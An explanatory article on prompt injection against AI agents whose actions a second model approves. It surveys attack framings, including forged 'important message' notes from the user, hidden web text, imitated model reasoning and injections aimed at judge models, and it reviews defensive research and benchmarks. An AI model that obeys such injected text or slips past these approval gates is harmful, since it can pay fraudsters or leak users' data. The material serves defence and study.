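# Prompt injection against AI agents whose actions are approved by a second model

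## AI agents, injected instructions and approval by a second model

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are programs that send mail, run commands, search a database or move money. In a prompt injection attack, someone with no authority over the agent writes text that the model reads and treats as an instruction. Because the agent could then make a payment or delete a file, some developers require each action to pass a check before it runs, and some use a second language model to do the checking.

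### How an agent works

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so an agent needs a surrounding program that acts on some of the model's output. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions describing the agent's job, and lists the tools the agent may use. The program places the system prompt at the start of the context, followed by the user's request. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The model then produces either an ordinary reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. A call to a payment tool, for instance, would contain a payee, an amount and an account number. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces a final reply instead of another call.

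By the fourth or fifth round, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the full text of whatever the agent has opened, all in one sequence. The developer can add labels to show which part is which, but the labels are more text in the same sequence. The model has no direct access to the payment system. It writes a request for the program to act on, so something else can inspect the request before the program acts.

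### Where the term came from

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of a translation prompt going wrong. The sentence to be translated contained a command to output some other phrase, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, duly produced the phrase. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". (A Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" that May, but Willison's post spread the term.)

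Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database query by pasting in a visitor's input, so a malicious visitor can type something that the database executes as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the input arrives. Willison hoped that language models could also take instructions and data separately. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

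In those first examples the attacker typed into the application directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, considered attacks in which the user is innocent and someone else has planted instructions in content the model will retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built themselves. Web page text invisible to human visitors was enough to steer the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar. They also listed email as a delivery route and foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read mail, look up private data and send mail. They observed that the attacker might not have to script the steps, because a model given only a goal could sometimes work them out.

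Direct injection arrives in the user's turn, and indirect injection arrives in content that the agent reads while working. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and targets the model's own safety training to get an answer that the model's maker trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, under which an attack counts as prompt injection only if it joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. The confusion persists. In April 2026, Google's report on injections in the wild described direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot.

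That report is also the best public sign that people have begun to try indirect injection in earnest. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month, for typical injection phrases. Its Gemini model sorted the hits by intent, and people then reviewed the results. Many of the injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A smaller group was meant to steal data or wipe the reader's machine, and this malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the counts behind that increase, and it judged most of the malicious attempts to be crude experiments by individuals. The search also did not cover email or most social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic measurement study, found injections on thousands of pages. Most were built from a small set of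 recurring templates, which suggests that people are copying from one another.

### The gate

An agent that falls for an injection can leak a record or make a transfer, whereas a chatbot only produces a bad sentence. For that reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls injection in agents a problem of authorisation. Authorisation here means the user's or developer's consent to a particular action. It is narrower than relevance, because many actions relate to a task without anyone having agreed to them.

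A gate is any check that decides whether a proposed action runs. When the agent produces a tool call, the surrounding program holds it and passes it to the gate, usually with some account of what the user wanted. If the gate approves, the program executes the call and the agent continues. If the gate refuses, the call doesn't run, and the agent may receive a notice of the refusal and propose something different.

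A check is a rule gate when fixed program logic computes the verdict, for example by blocking payments above 10,000 euros or mail to addresses outside the company. It is a model gate when a language model or another learned classifier produces the verdict. The most important kind here is the action judge, which compares a proposed tool call with what the user asked for. Developers also use detectors, which are models that estimate whether a piece of text contains an injection. Unlike action judges, detectors do not assess the proposed action.

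A model gate is attractive because users make requests in ordinary language, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every request. A model can process an instruction such as "pay the invoices that match" and assess whether a given transfer fits it.

The objection that a model screening for injections can itself be injected is nearly as old as the term "prompt injection". Willison's 2022 post discussed the suggestion of using more AI to detect attacks, and included an example by Marco Buono in which the inspected text contained a remark addressed to the detector, which then reported that no injection had taken place. Narisetty and colleagues make the same point, citing guidance from OWASP, a software-security organisation. How much this matters for an action judge depends heavily on how much of the outsider's text reaches it.

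### Who controls what

The developer, the user and an outsider can all write text that ends up in the agent's context, but only the developer and the user are entitled to give the agent instructions. The developer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and sets up the second model that approves the agent's actions. The user writes the request. The outsider can write only into content that the agent reads while carrying out the request.

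Narisetty and colleagues set out what they describe as the standard threat model for the field. The trusted inputs are the system prompt and the user's own words. The untrusted inputs are web pages, files, email, tool results, the output of other agents and the agent's own saved memory. The attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system works, including its defences, and can revise the attack after every failure. An attacker who revises attacks in this way is called adaptive. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or the software that enforces the gate's verdict.

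These requirements are modest. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker never needs access to the conversation between user and agent. A document or database record works as well as a web page. The outsider can also be a legitimate company. Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that requested local data and operating instructions, which it described as an anti-abuse measure, and said in December 2026 that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

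The model is vulnerable because it treats the user's text as trusted. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website adds an injection to text that a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the text into a chatbot, the chatbot receives the injected instruction as part of the user's message.

### A bookkeeping assistant

For example, a joinery firm might use an agent for its accounts. The agent can read the inbox, look up purchase orders and make payments, but a second model must approve every payment. The office manager asks the agent to pay the invoices in the inbox that match purchase orders.

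Five invoices are in order. For each one, the agent opens the email, looks up the purchase order, finds that the amounts match and proposes a payment. The gate approves the payment, and the program makes it.

The sixth email comes from a stranger. It mentions the firm's timber supplier, with whom the firm has an open order for 4,800 euros, and includes a passage marked high priority saying that the supplier's money must now go to a different bank account. The office manager may never have seen this passage. IEEE Spectrum describes emails that carry an injection in their plain-text version while the mail program displays another version, and notes that an assistant with inbox access can act on a message the instant it arrives.

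When the agent opens the email, the whole body goes into the model's context, below the system prompt and the manager's request. The model may ignore the passage or warn the manager. Or it may treat the passage as an instruction and output a tool call to pay the timber supplier 4,800 euros, using the account number given in the email.

The gate now has to approve or refuse a payment that looks much like the previous five. The supplier is real, the amount is right and the order is open. Only the account number is wrong, because of its provenance (the record of which source a value came from). It came from a stranger's email. If the gate receives only the manager's request and the proposed call, it has little basis for refusing, and the payment goes through. If it also receives the supplier's entry in the firm's own records, the two account numbers disagree and it has grounds to refuse. The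 payment is related to the task in both cases, but nobody at the firm consented to it.

Something similar has appeared on live websites. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a site that posed as the home of a programming library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small "licence fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler then built a test agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it on 26 models, four of which made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but never the amount the site requested, so there is no evidence that the trick had worked on a real victim. Zscaler suspects that the attacker asked for only a few dollars to stay within an agent's usual spending limit.

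### Three measures of error

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in the attacker's intended action. Suppose a tester plants versions of the timber email in 200 copies of the inbox, and in 40 of the runs the agent proposes the payment to the wrong account. Without a gate, all 40 payments go out, so the attack success rate is 20%.

With the gate switched on, 34 of the 40 payments stop and 6 go through. The gate's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, is 6 out of 40, or 15%. The attack success rate falls to 6 out of 200, or 3%. In general:

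attack success rate = (share of attempts in which the agent proposes the action) × (miss rate of the gate)

In this example, the system's attack success rate is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3%. The same rate could come from an agent that rarely follows injected instructions and a gate that misses most dangerous calls (0.04 × 0.75), or from an agent that often follows them and a gate that misses few (0.60 × 0.05). The attack success rate of a whole system is therefore weak evidence of how well its gate works. The multiplication is valid only if the miss rate was measured on the calls that the attacked agent proposed. A miss rate measured on other dangerous calls may be far off, particularly once an attacker starts looking for calls that this gate misses.

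A gate that refused everything would have a miss rate of zero and be of no use to anyone. Hence the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that a check stops. If the gate refuses 20 of 1,000 genuine payments, its false-block rate is 2%. That sounds small, but genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. In a month with 1,000 genuine payments and a single fraudulent proposal, the gate would issue about 21 refusals, and 20 of them would be mistakes. Google met the same imbalance in its scan of the web, where most of the hits from a simple search were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. (Many papers call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-block rate the false-positive rate. Both terms apply to detectors too, with texts in place of actions.)

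An attack success rate should also be reported with the number of attempts, because an outsider can send more than one email. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures that Anthropic published for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, which it has since superseded. In coding tasks, a tool that adapts its attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and about 99% with a hundred. The measured rate rises more slowly, presumably because some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

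## Why a model obeys instructions that claim priority

The passage in the timber email was labeled high-priority, but the stranger who wrote it had no right to instruct the firm's agent. Claimed priority is part of the wording, such as "urgent", "important message" or "from the administrator". Authority depends on who wrote the text and whether the developer or the user allowed that person to instruct the agent. Anyone who can write an email can add such a label, so the label is no evidence of authority.

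The office manager's request had full authority, but nothing in it was labelled as authoritative. A human bookkeeper who doubted the stranger's email could call the supplier on the number in the firm's files, but a model has only its context to rely on, and the attacker wrote part of that context.

A model can't tell from the text alone whether a claim of priority is true. If the firm's IT administrator publishes new instructions for agents on a web page, the model receives the same words that a forger could have written. To let the administrator instruct the agent, the developer has to provide a route that outsiders cannot write to, such as the system prompt.

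### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are numbered words and word fragments. The surrounding program also inserts role markers, special tokens that show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool result begins and ends. Because the program controls these markers, not the outsider, they look like a sound basis for telling instructions from data.

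The markers that label text as coming from a user or a tool reach the model in the same way as every other token. A processor can block the execution of anything in a region of memory marked as data, but a language model has no equivalent mechanism. It has learned from examples that text after a tool marker usually calls for a different response from text after a user marker, and other cues can outweigh what it learned.

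Models learn some of those other cues in training. Developers reward a model for carrying out instructions, which, according to Narisetty and colleagues, produces a model that follows them wherever they appear. The markers and the writing style also tend to go together in ordinary conversations, because text in the user's turn is usually phrased like a user's request. A model that relied on the phrasing would do about as well in such conversations as one that relied on the marker, which may be why models learn to use both.

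Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested which cue a model follows when the two conflict. They took neutral passages of web text and placed each one inside the markers for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. Ye and colleagues call the probability that the probe assigns to the user role "Userness".

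Next they took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool markers, as happens when an attacker hides a command in a web page. If the models relied on the markers, Userness should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% across four open models, while the same measure for the tool role never exceeded 20%. These models internally represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text from a user.

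The system prompt has a related weakness. Ye and colleagues found that the further along a token sits in the context, the less the model represents it as system text, and that inserting system markers later in the context made no difference. They suggest this explains why Qin and colleagues found in 2024 that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. The rule about untrusted email may therefore be less effective at the end of a long system prompt than in the first few lines.

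Ye and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, by Geng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. These results don't show whether the model mistook the instruction's source or identified it correctly and followed the instruction anyway. The probe results support the first explanation, at least for the models Ye and colleagues examined, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters. Running the same test on a commercial model requires access to its activations.

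### Measuring the separation of instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the problem into a quantity. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction argument and a data argument. Its output is a probability distribution over possible replies. Let s be a task, d the data for that task, and x a probe, meaning here a short extra instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is

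sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

The plus sign joins two pieces of text, D measures how different two probability distributions are, and E is the average over many choices of s, d and x. The score is the average difference between the model's replies when the probe is in the data and its replies when the same probe is in the instructions. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would reply the same way in both cases and score zero.

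Nobody can compute this exactly, because the set of possible replies is too large and many vendors do not disclose their models' probabilities. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a telltale answer, which they call a witness. In one example the task is to classify the sentiment of a business report, and the probe is a request for the name for a group of crows. The word "murder" would hardly ever appear in a sentiment analysis, so its presence shows that the model carried out the probe. If wᵢ is the witness for test i, yᵢᴵ the reply with the probe among the instructions and yᵢᴰ the reply with the probe in the data, then

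empirical separation = (number of tests with wᵢ in yᵢᴵ but not in yᵢᴰ) ÷ (number of tests with wᵢ in yᵢᴵ)

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 probes when they are instructions, and still answers 600 of those 800 when they are in the data. Its separation is 200 out of 800, or 25%. Zverev and colleagues also report the share of probes that the model answers as instructions, here 80%, which they call utility. Without the utility figure, a model could look well protected only because it is too weak to answer the same probe in both places.

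Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 tests on each of nine models from 2023 and 2024, with instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message. Separation scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, meaning it carried out about four in five of the embedded probes that it could answer. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, well above GPT-4. The researchers suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, whereas larger ones do both.

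The basic set-up is a hard test because developers train models to act on what is in the user's message. A prompt that explicitly marked which part was data raised GPT-4's separation score to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped generate the tests, and it still carried out hundreds of probes. The same kind of prompt raised the average score of the seven open models only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Further training raised that average to 95.5%, but utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

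Half of the probes were plain questions. The other half used insistent wording that presented the question as something to answer before the main task. Comparing the two halves measures the effect of claimed priority fairly directly, because the questions were harmless and none of the probes involved impersonation.

| Model | Separation, neutral wording | Separation, insistent wording |
|---|---|---|
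| GPT-4 | 37.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 61.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 39.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| Starling (7B) | 19.5% | 9.1% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 35.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 63.4% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 72.9% | 73.4% |

Seven of the nine models separated instructions from data less well when the wording was insistent. With insistent wording, the share of probes in the data that GPT-4 carried out rose from about 63% to about 92%. GPT-4's separation was also lower when the probe came after the data (13.1%) than when it came before (28.6%).

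### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Programmers have dealt with this confusion of data with commands before. Narisetty and colleagues list buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a page's code. In these cases, as with SQL injection, the lasting fix was a boundary in the software, not better recognition of malicious input.

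In databases, that boundary depends on SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser determine which parts of a query are commands and which are values before a visitor types anything. Natural language has no such division, so "Please confirm by Friday" can be an instruction in one email and a quotation in another.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and values by different processes, while a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. He accepts that the two attacks look alike, as when a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. But he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection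 as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. He worries that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few had secured.

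Narisetty and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the separation inside the model. The measurements they cite, from Zverev and colleagues, don't support so strong a conclusion. Zverev and colleagues themselves say that experiments can't prove a separation is impossible, and that a different architecture might achieve one.

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still act on false data, just as a parameterised query can store a false account number. In the timber case, the agent might treat the whole email as data and still copy the wrong account number into the payment. Catching that error requires checking the number itself or its provenance, which some defences track in software.

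### Delegated instructions and genuine emergencies

Sometimes a user wants the agent to follow instructions in an email. Suppose the office manager writes, "Do what the architect's email asks." The architect wants a revised quote and a delivery date, and the agent should supply both. The architect's requests carry some of the manager's authority because she told the agent to follow them.

It is harder to say how much authority she has lent. If the email also contains a line requesting the firm's customer list, her instruction literally covers that request. But she may never have read the line, and if she didn't, she has not authorised the agent to send the list. The agent should send the quote and ask her about the list, even if the line is marked "urgent".

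This case also shows the limits of the separation score. If the task is to carry out whatever the data contains, a model that works correctly will answer the probe in both positions and score zero. A low score indicates a defect only when the user wanted the model to read, summarise or analyse the data, as in Zverev and colleagues' tests.

Urgent notices are sometimes genuine. The timber supplier might write, truthfully, that it will cancel tomorrow's delivery unless somebody confirms by five o'clock. The firm would lose the delivery if the agent discarded the message because urgent language is suspicious, but an agent that confirmed on its own might commit the firm to something nobody had agreed to. The manager needs this information quickly, so the agent should tell her at once and let her decide.

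Zverev and colleagues give an example of a model getting this wrong with no attacker involved. They set up a simulated email assistant on Phi-3-medium, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it to summarise some messages. One was a friendly note from a colleague about a team-building event, asking the recipient to send a quick confirmation. The model produced a tool call to send it. The request was meant for the user, who might well have wanted to reply later or not at all.

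The opposite mistake is to train a model to distrust particular kinds of request. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained to distrust file uploads will also distrust an upload that its own user requests. It would then be judging whether the action seems acceptable when it should be determining who requested it.

### The "important message" template

The separation tests involved no tools and no attacker. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that includes both. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 user tasks include paying the bill in a named file and inviting a colleague whose address is on her website. Each injection task gives the attacker a goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing user tasks with injection tasks within each setting gives 629 test cases.

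The attacker's text is always somewhere the agent has to look to do the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model for scoring because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the scorer.

They then kept the attacker's goals fixed and varied the wording around them. On GPT-4o, a plain request written like a to-do note succeeded in 3.7% of cases, and a command to disregard earlier instructions in 5.4%. Adding an emphatic "important" label to such a command raised the rate to only 5.7%.

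The "important message" template did far better. It presents the attacker's goal as a polite, signed note from the user to the model that names both. The goal becomes a step to complete before the original task, which the model isn't told to abandon.

Debenedetti and colleagues report two success rates for this template on GPT-4o, 47.7% and 57.7%. The lower figure is probably right. It matches their test of the names below, and picking the best of the four wordings for every case gave 57.6%, a rate that no single wording can exceed.

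So the word "important" achieved little by itself. The successful template combined it with a claim about who was speaking and a request that didn't conflict with the user's task, and comparing the templates doesn't show how much each part contributed. A separate test varied only the names. Correct names barely helped the attacker. The attack succeeded 47.7% of the time with both correct names and 45.8% with generic references to "the user" and "the model". A wrong name, which contradicted the rest of the context, roughly halved the success rate, to 23.2% when the user's name was wrong and 23.7% when the model's was.

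The wording of an injected instruction therefore has a large effect on how many dangerous calls a gate has to catch. The gate in the earlier example misses 15% of dangerous calls. If the agent proposes the attacker's action in 3.7% of attempts, about 0.5% of attempts get through. If it does so in 47.7% of attempts, about 7% get through the same gate.

The template succeeded in 92% of cases in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. It worked best near the end of a tool's output, where it succeeded up to 70% of the time. It rarely worked when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Its success rate ranged from about 1% against Command R+ to 47.7% against GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.9%. The weakest models were often safe only because they could not complete the attacker's task.

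### Do newer models ignore such labels?

Those models date from 2024, and there is good evidence that many newer ones recognise a forged message from the user. Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a computer's command line and asked it to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. They ran 100 such attacks on each of six OpenAI models from 2025. Five of them, including GPT-5, uploaded the file in at most 2% of runs, while the smallest open model, gpt-oss-20b, did so in 26%. The test differed from AgentDojo's, so the gap between 47.7% and 2% doesn't measure progress, but the results show that simple impersonation now rarely works on some models.

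Most injections on the open web follow a few common templates. Researchers still use the AgentDojo template. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses it as the severe attack in its tests of gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

It is less clear what the models have learned. A model might ignore a fake command because it identifies the text as tool output, in which case new wording should make no difference. Or it might have learned from training examples that commands to upload secrets are usually attacks, so an attacker who finds an unfamiliar form may succeed. Ye and colleagues argue for the second explanation. When they added text imitating the model's own private reasoning, the attack's success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on all six models, including those that had resisted the plain command.

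Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of claimed identity directly. They wrote 212 framings around one fixed command, some of which declared that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attempts with the framings placed in random web pages. They measured Userness on the command alone. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating who was speaking therefore changed how the model represented the command that followed. Userness still predicted success among framings that declared the same role, so the declaration did not fully explain the attack's success.

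NIST, the US standards institute, similarly concludes from its own work on agent hijacking that a new system may withstand the attacks its developers know about while red teams (testers who play the attacker) find other weaknesses. Developers can also train models specifically to rank instructions by source, which probably accounts for some of the resistance in the 2025 models. General capability does not seem to provide this resistance, since GPT-4 separated instructions from data less well than GPT-3.5, and more capable agents tended to be easier to hijack in AgentDojo.

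## What the second model is asked to judge

A developer who uses a second model to check an agent's actions has to choose what question to give it. Published designs use three questions, which are easy to confuse.

The second model may be asked whether an email, web page or file contains an injected instruction. A detector of this kind takes the text, sometimes with the user's request for context, and outputs a score or a yes-or-no answer. It tends to miss injected instructions that aren't phrased as instructions, and to block legitimate messages that contain instructions.

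The second model can be asked whether a proposed action serves the user's request. It compares the request with the tool call and outputs a verdict. When asked this, it typically errs by approving an action that is relevant to the request but that nobody agreed to.

The authorisation question is whether the user consented to this action, with this payee and this account number. To answer it, the judge needs the user's request, the tool call and some record of where each value in the call came from. The judge again decides whether to run the call or stop it. It can make errors when the request leaves something open, because it then has to guess what the user would have accepted.

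Nearly all the published figures for these designs come from the people who built them. Most of the figures come from tests on fixed sets of attacks that nobody revised after seeing the defence. Several defences that score well on such sets do much worse against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Does this text contain an injected instruction?

PromptGuard 2 is a detector that Meta released as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of checks for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small classifier with two versions, of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It needs so little compute that it can scan every user message and every tool result. It scores the outsider's text directly, and if the score is high enough, the program can drop the page before the agent reads it.

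The first PromptGuard was meant to detect any text that might pull an agent away from its goal. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Meta narrowed the second version to explicit techniques, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. On a private English test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the larger second-version model caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for the first version.

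On AgentDojo, the same classifier reduced the attack success rate only from 17.6% to 7.5%. That test used the polite "important message" template, which probably contains fewer of the explicit commands that the classifier detects.

Before the agent reads a tool result, *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asks a general-purpose language model whether the result contains an injection. If the model finds one, it copies out the offending words. Ordinary code then finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes them and passes the rest to the agent, which can carry on with the user's task.

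With GPT-4.1 as the guard, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results on AgentDojo and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero, where Shi and colleagues counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four standard attacks achieved it. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so the same model that carried out more than half of the attackers' goals while working on the user's task detected almost every injection when its only task was to look for them.

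Weaker models did worse. GPT-3.5 couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection", and as a guard it missed 60.2% of contaminated results. Adding a definition to its instructions lowered the miss rate to 15.7% but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. Even at GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate of 0.56%, an agent that read 50 clean tool results per job would have at least one flagged in about a quarter of its jobs, if the errors were independent.

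Neither detector can do much about text that looks innocent. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that got past PromptArmor. It read like a company procedure for new staff, and following it meant sending the firm's Slack messages to an outside address. A real firm might have a procedure like that, so somebody would have to look outside the text to find out whether this one did.

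### Does this action serve the user's task?

LlamaFirewall also contains an action judge, AlignmentCheck, which its developers call experimental. After each step, a large language model receives the user's original message, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest call. It writes a short analysis and outputs "true" if the agent is pursuing an unintended goal.

Chennabasappa and colleagues leave tool results out of this record to keep injections away from the judge, but an injection can still reach it through the agent's reasoning. In one of their published examples, the user wants some Halloween shopping done, and a product search returns a line written to look as if the user has changed their mind. The agent then states as fact in its reasoning that the user has changed the request, and proposes to list some saved apartments. All six Llama models that judged this case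 flagged it, since the user's original message was still about shopping, though the smallest gave a reason that had nothing to do with apartments. A false change of mind that stayed closer to shopping would have been harder to catch.

One argument for showing the judge the agent's reasoning is that agents often write down why they are doing something, including that a website told them to, and the judge can notice this. He and colleagues are more suspicious of the reasoning because a hijacked agent can just as easily write a plausible excuse.

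On Meta's own benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, AlignmentCheck running on Llama 4 Maverick caught over 83% of the hijackings and flagged 2.5% of the harmless runs. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%, while the share of user tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. Adding PromptGuard 2 lowered these rates to 1.75% and 42.7%. All the AgentDojo figures come from stored records of ten models under a single attack template. A flag ended the count for that run, so the test doesn't measure what an agent would have proposed after a refusal.

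The judge's instructions limit what it can catch. It must approve an action that is related to the user's objective, even if the action is "not directly aligned", and it must approve when in doubt. This keeps false blocks down, because agents often take roundabout steps, but it also means the judge checks whether an action is relevant to the objective rather than whether the user consented to it.

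*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) keeps outside text away from part of the check by giving a separate planning model only the user's request and the list of tools. This model lists the expected calls and their arguments in advance. Fixed rules then pass a proposed call that matches the plan exactly and block any call to a tool that isn't in the plan. If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "last_week" against "lastweek", or a departure from what the user wanted. This verifier reads the agent's reasoning as well as the call, and an attacker might influence either of them, though not the plan.

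Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, with an agent instructed to obey any command it found in a tool result. PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. Its rules alone also did this, but they raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The verifier model's role was to let harmless calls through, and adding it cut the false alarm rates to about 1% and 3%.

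InjecAgent's user tasks involve 17 tools and its attacks involve 62, so probably few of the attacks could be carried out through a call already in the plan. Plans also go out of date as the agent learns things. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well predictions matched what agents went on to do. Plans written at the start scored between about 10% and 16% with no attack present, while predictions of the next tool, updated at every step, scored between 59% and 72%.

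### Did the user authorise this action?

A request such as "pay my latest electricity bill" gives no amount or account, so the agent has to take both from a document. Comparing the call with the request won't show whether it took the right ones. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for such requests. Of these designs, it comes closest to judging whether the action was authorised, because it checks both the evidence for each value and whether the call stays within the limits of what the user asked for.

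ARGUS treats the system prompt and the user's request as trustworthy. A model reads the request and derives three constraints that the finished task must satisfy. Whenever the agent reads something new, a model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or contains a claim that no trusted source supports, such as a bill that cites a "compliance policy" when the agent has never looked up any such policy.

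When the agent proposes a call that would change something, another model traces each argument back to the passages that support it. If any of those passages is anomalous, a further check determines whether the benign passages alone would give the argument the same value. A final check compares the whole action with the three constraints. If the call fails, the agent gets a hint, such as to verify the payee, and can try again.

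Weng and colleagues also built a benchmark, AgentLure, with eight kinds of attack on each of 40 tasks that depend on what the agent reads. GPT-4o-mini served as both the agent and the checker. ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, a difference of two tasks. With a simpler defence, which allowed only the tools that the user's request implied, the attack success rate was 8.8% and the agent completed 65% of the tasks.

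Most of the protection came from labelling the passages. Without that step, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence. When Weng and colleagues instead dropped the three constraints and compared actions with the raw request, the rate was 8.1%. So ARGUS relies heavily on a model that reads and judges the outsider's text, much as a detector does. Unlike a detector, ARGUS leaves an anomalous passage in the agent's context and counts it against a call only if the call depends on it.

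Calls that only read something skip the audit, so it matters which tools a developer classifies as read-only. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent leaks a user's chat history by fetching a web page, with the stolen text included in the URL.

### Did outside text cause the call?

AttriGuard and ActGuard test whether untrusted text drove the agent to make the call, rather than trying to establish what the user consented to. The theory is that a legitimate call follows from the user's request.

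He and colleagues define the control effect of outside text on a call c as

control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes c after reading the tool results as they arrived, and p₀(c) is the probability when the same results can supply facts but cannot steer the agent. Suppose the agent proposes to email a file 90% of the time after reading the original message and 3% of the time after reading a neutral version. The control effect is log(0.90/0.03), or about 3.4 with natural logarithms. For a payment the user asked for, the probabilities might be 90% and 85%, giving a control effect of about 0.06.

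Nobody can compute this exactly for a commercial agent, since the vendor hides the probabilities and a perfectly neutral version of an email doesn't exist. AttriGuard approximates it by running the agent twice. For the second run, a model rewrites each tool result, turning code-like structures into sentences, changing "you should" into a report of what the text states, and weakening claims that one step makes another necessary. The agent then chooses its next action again, with the same action history but the rewritten results.

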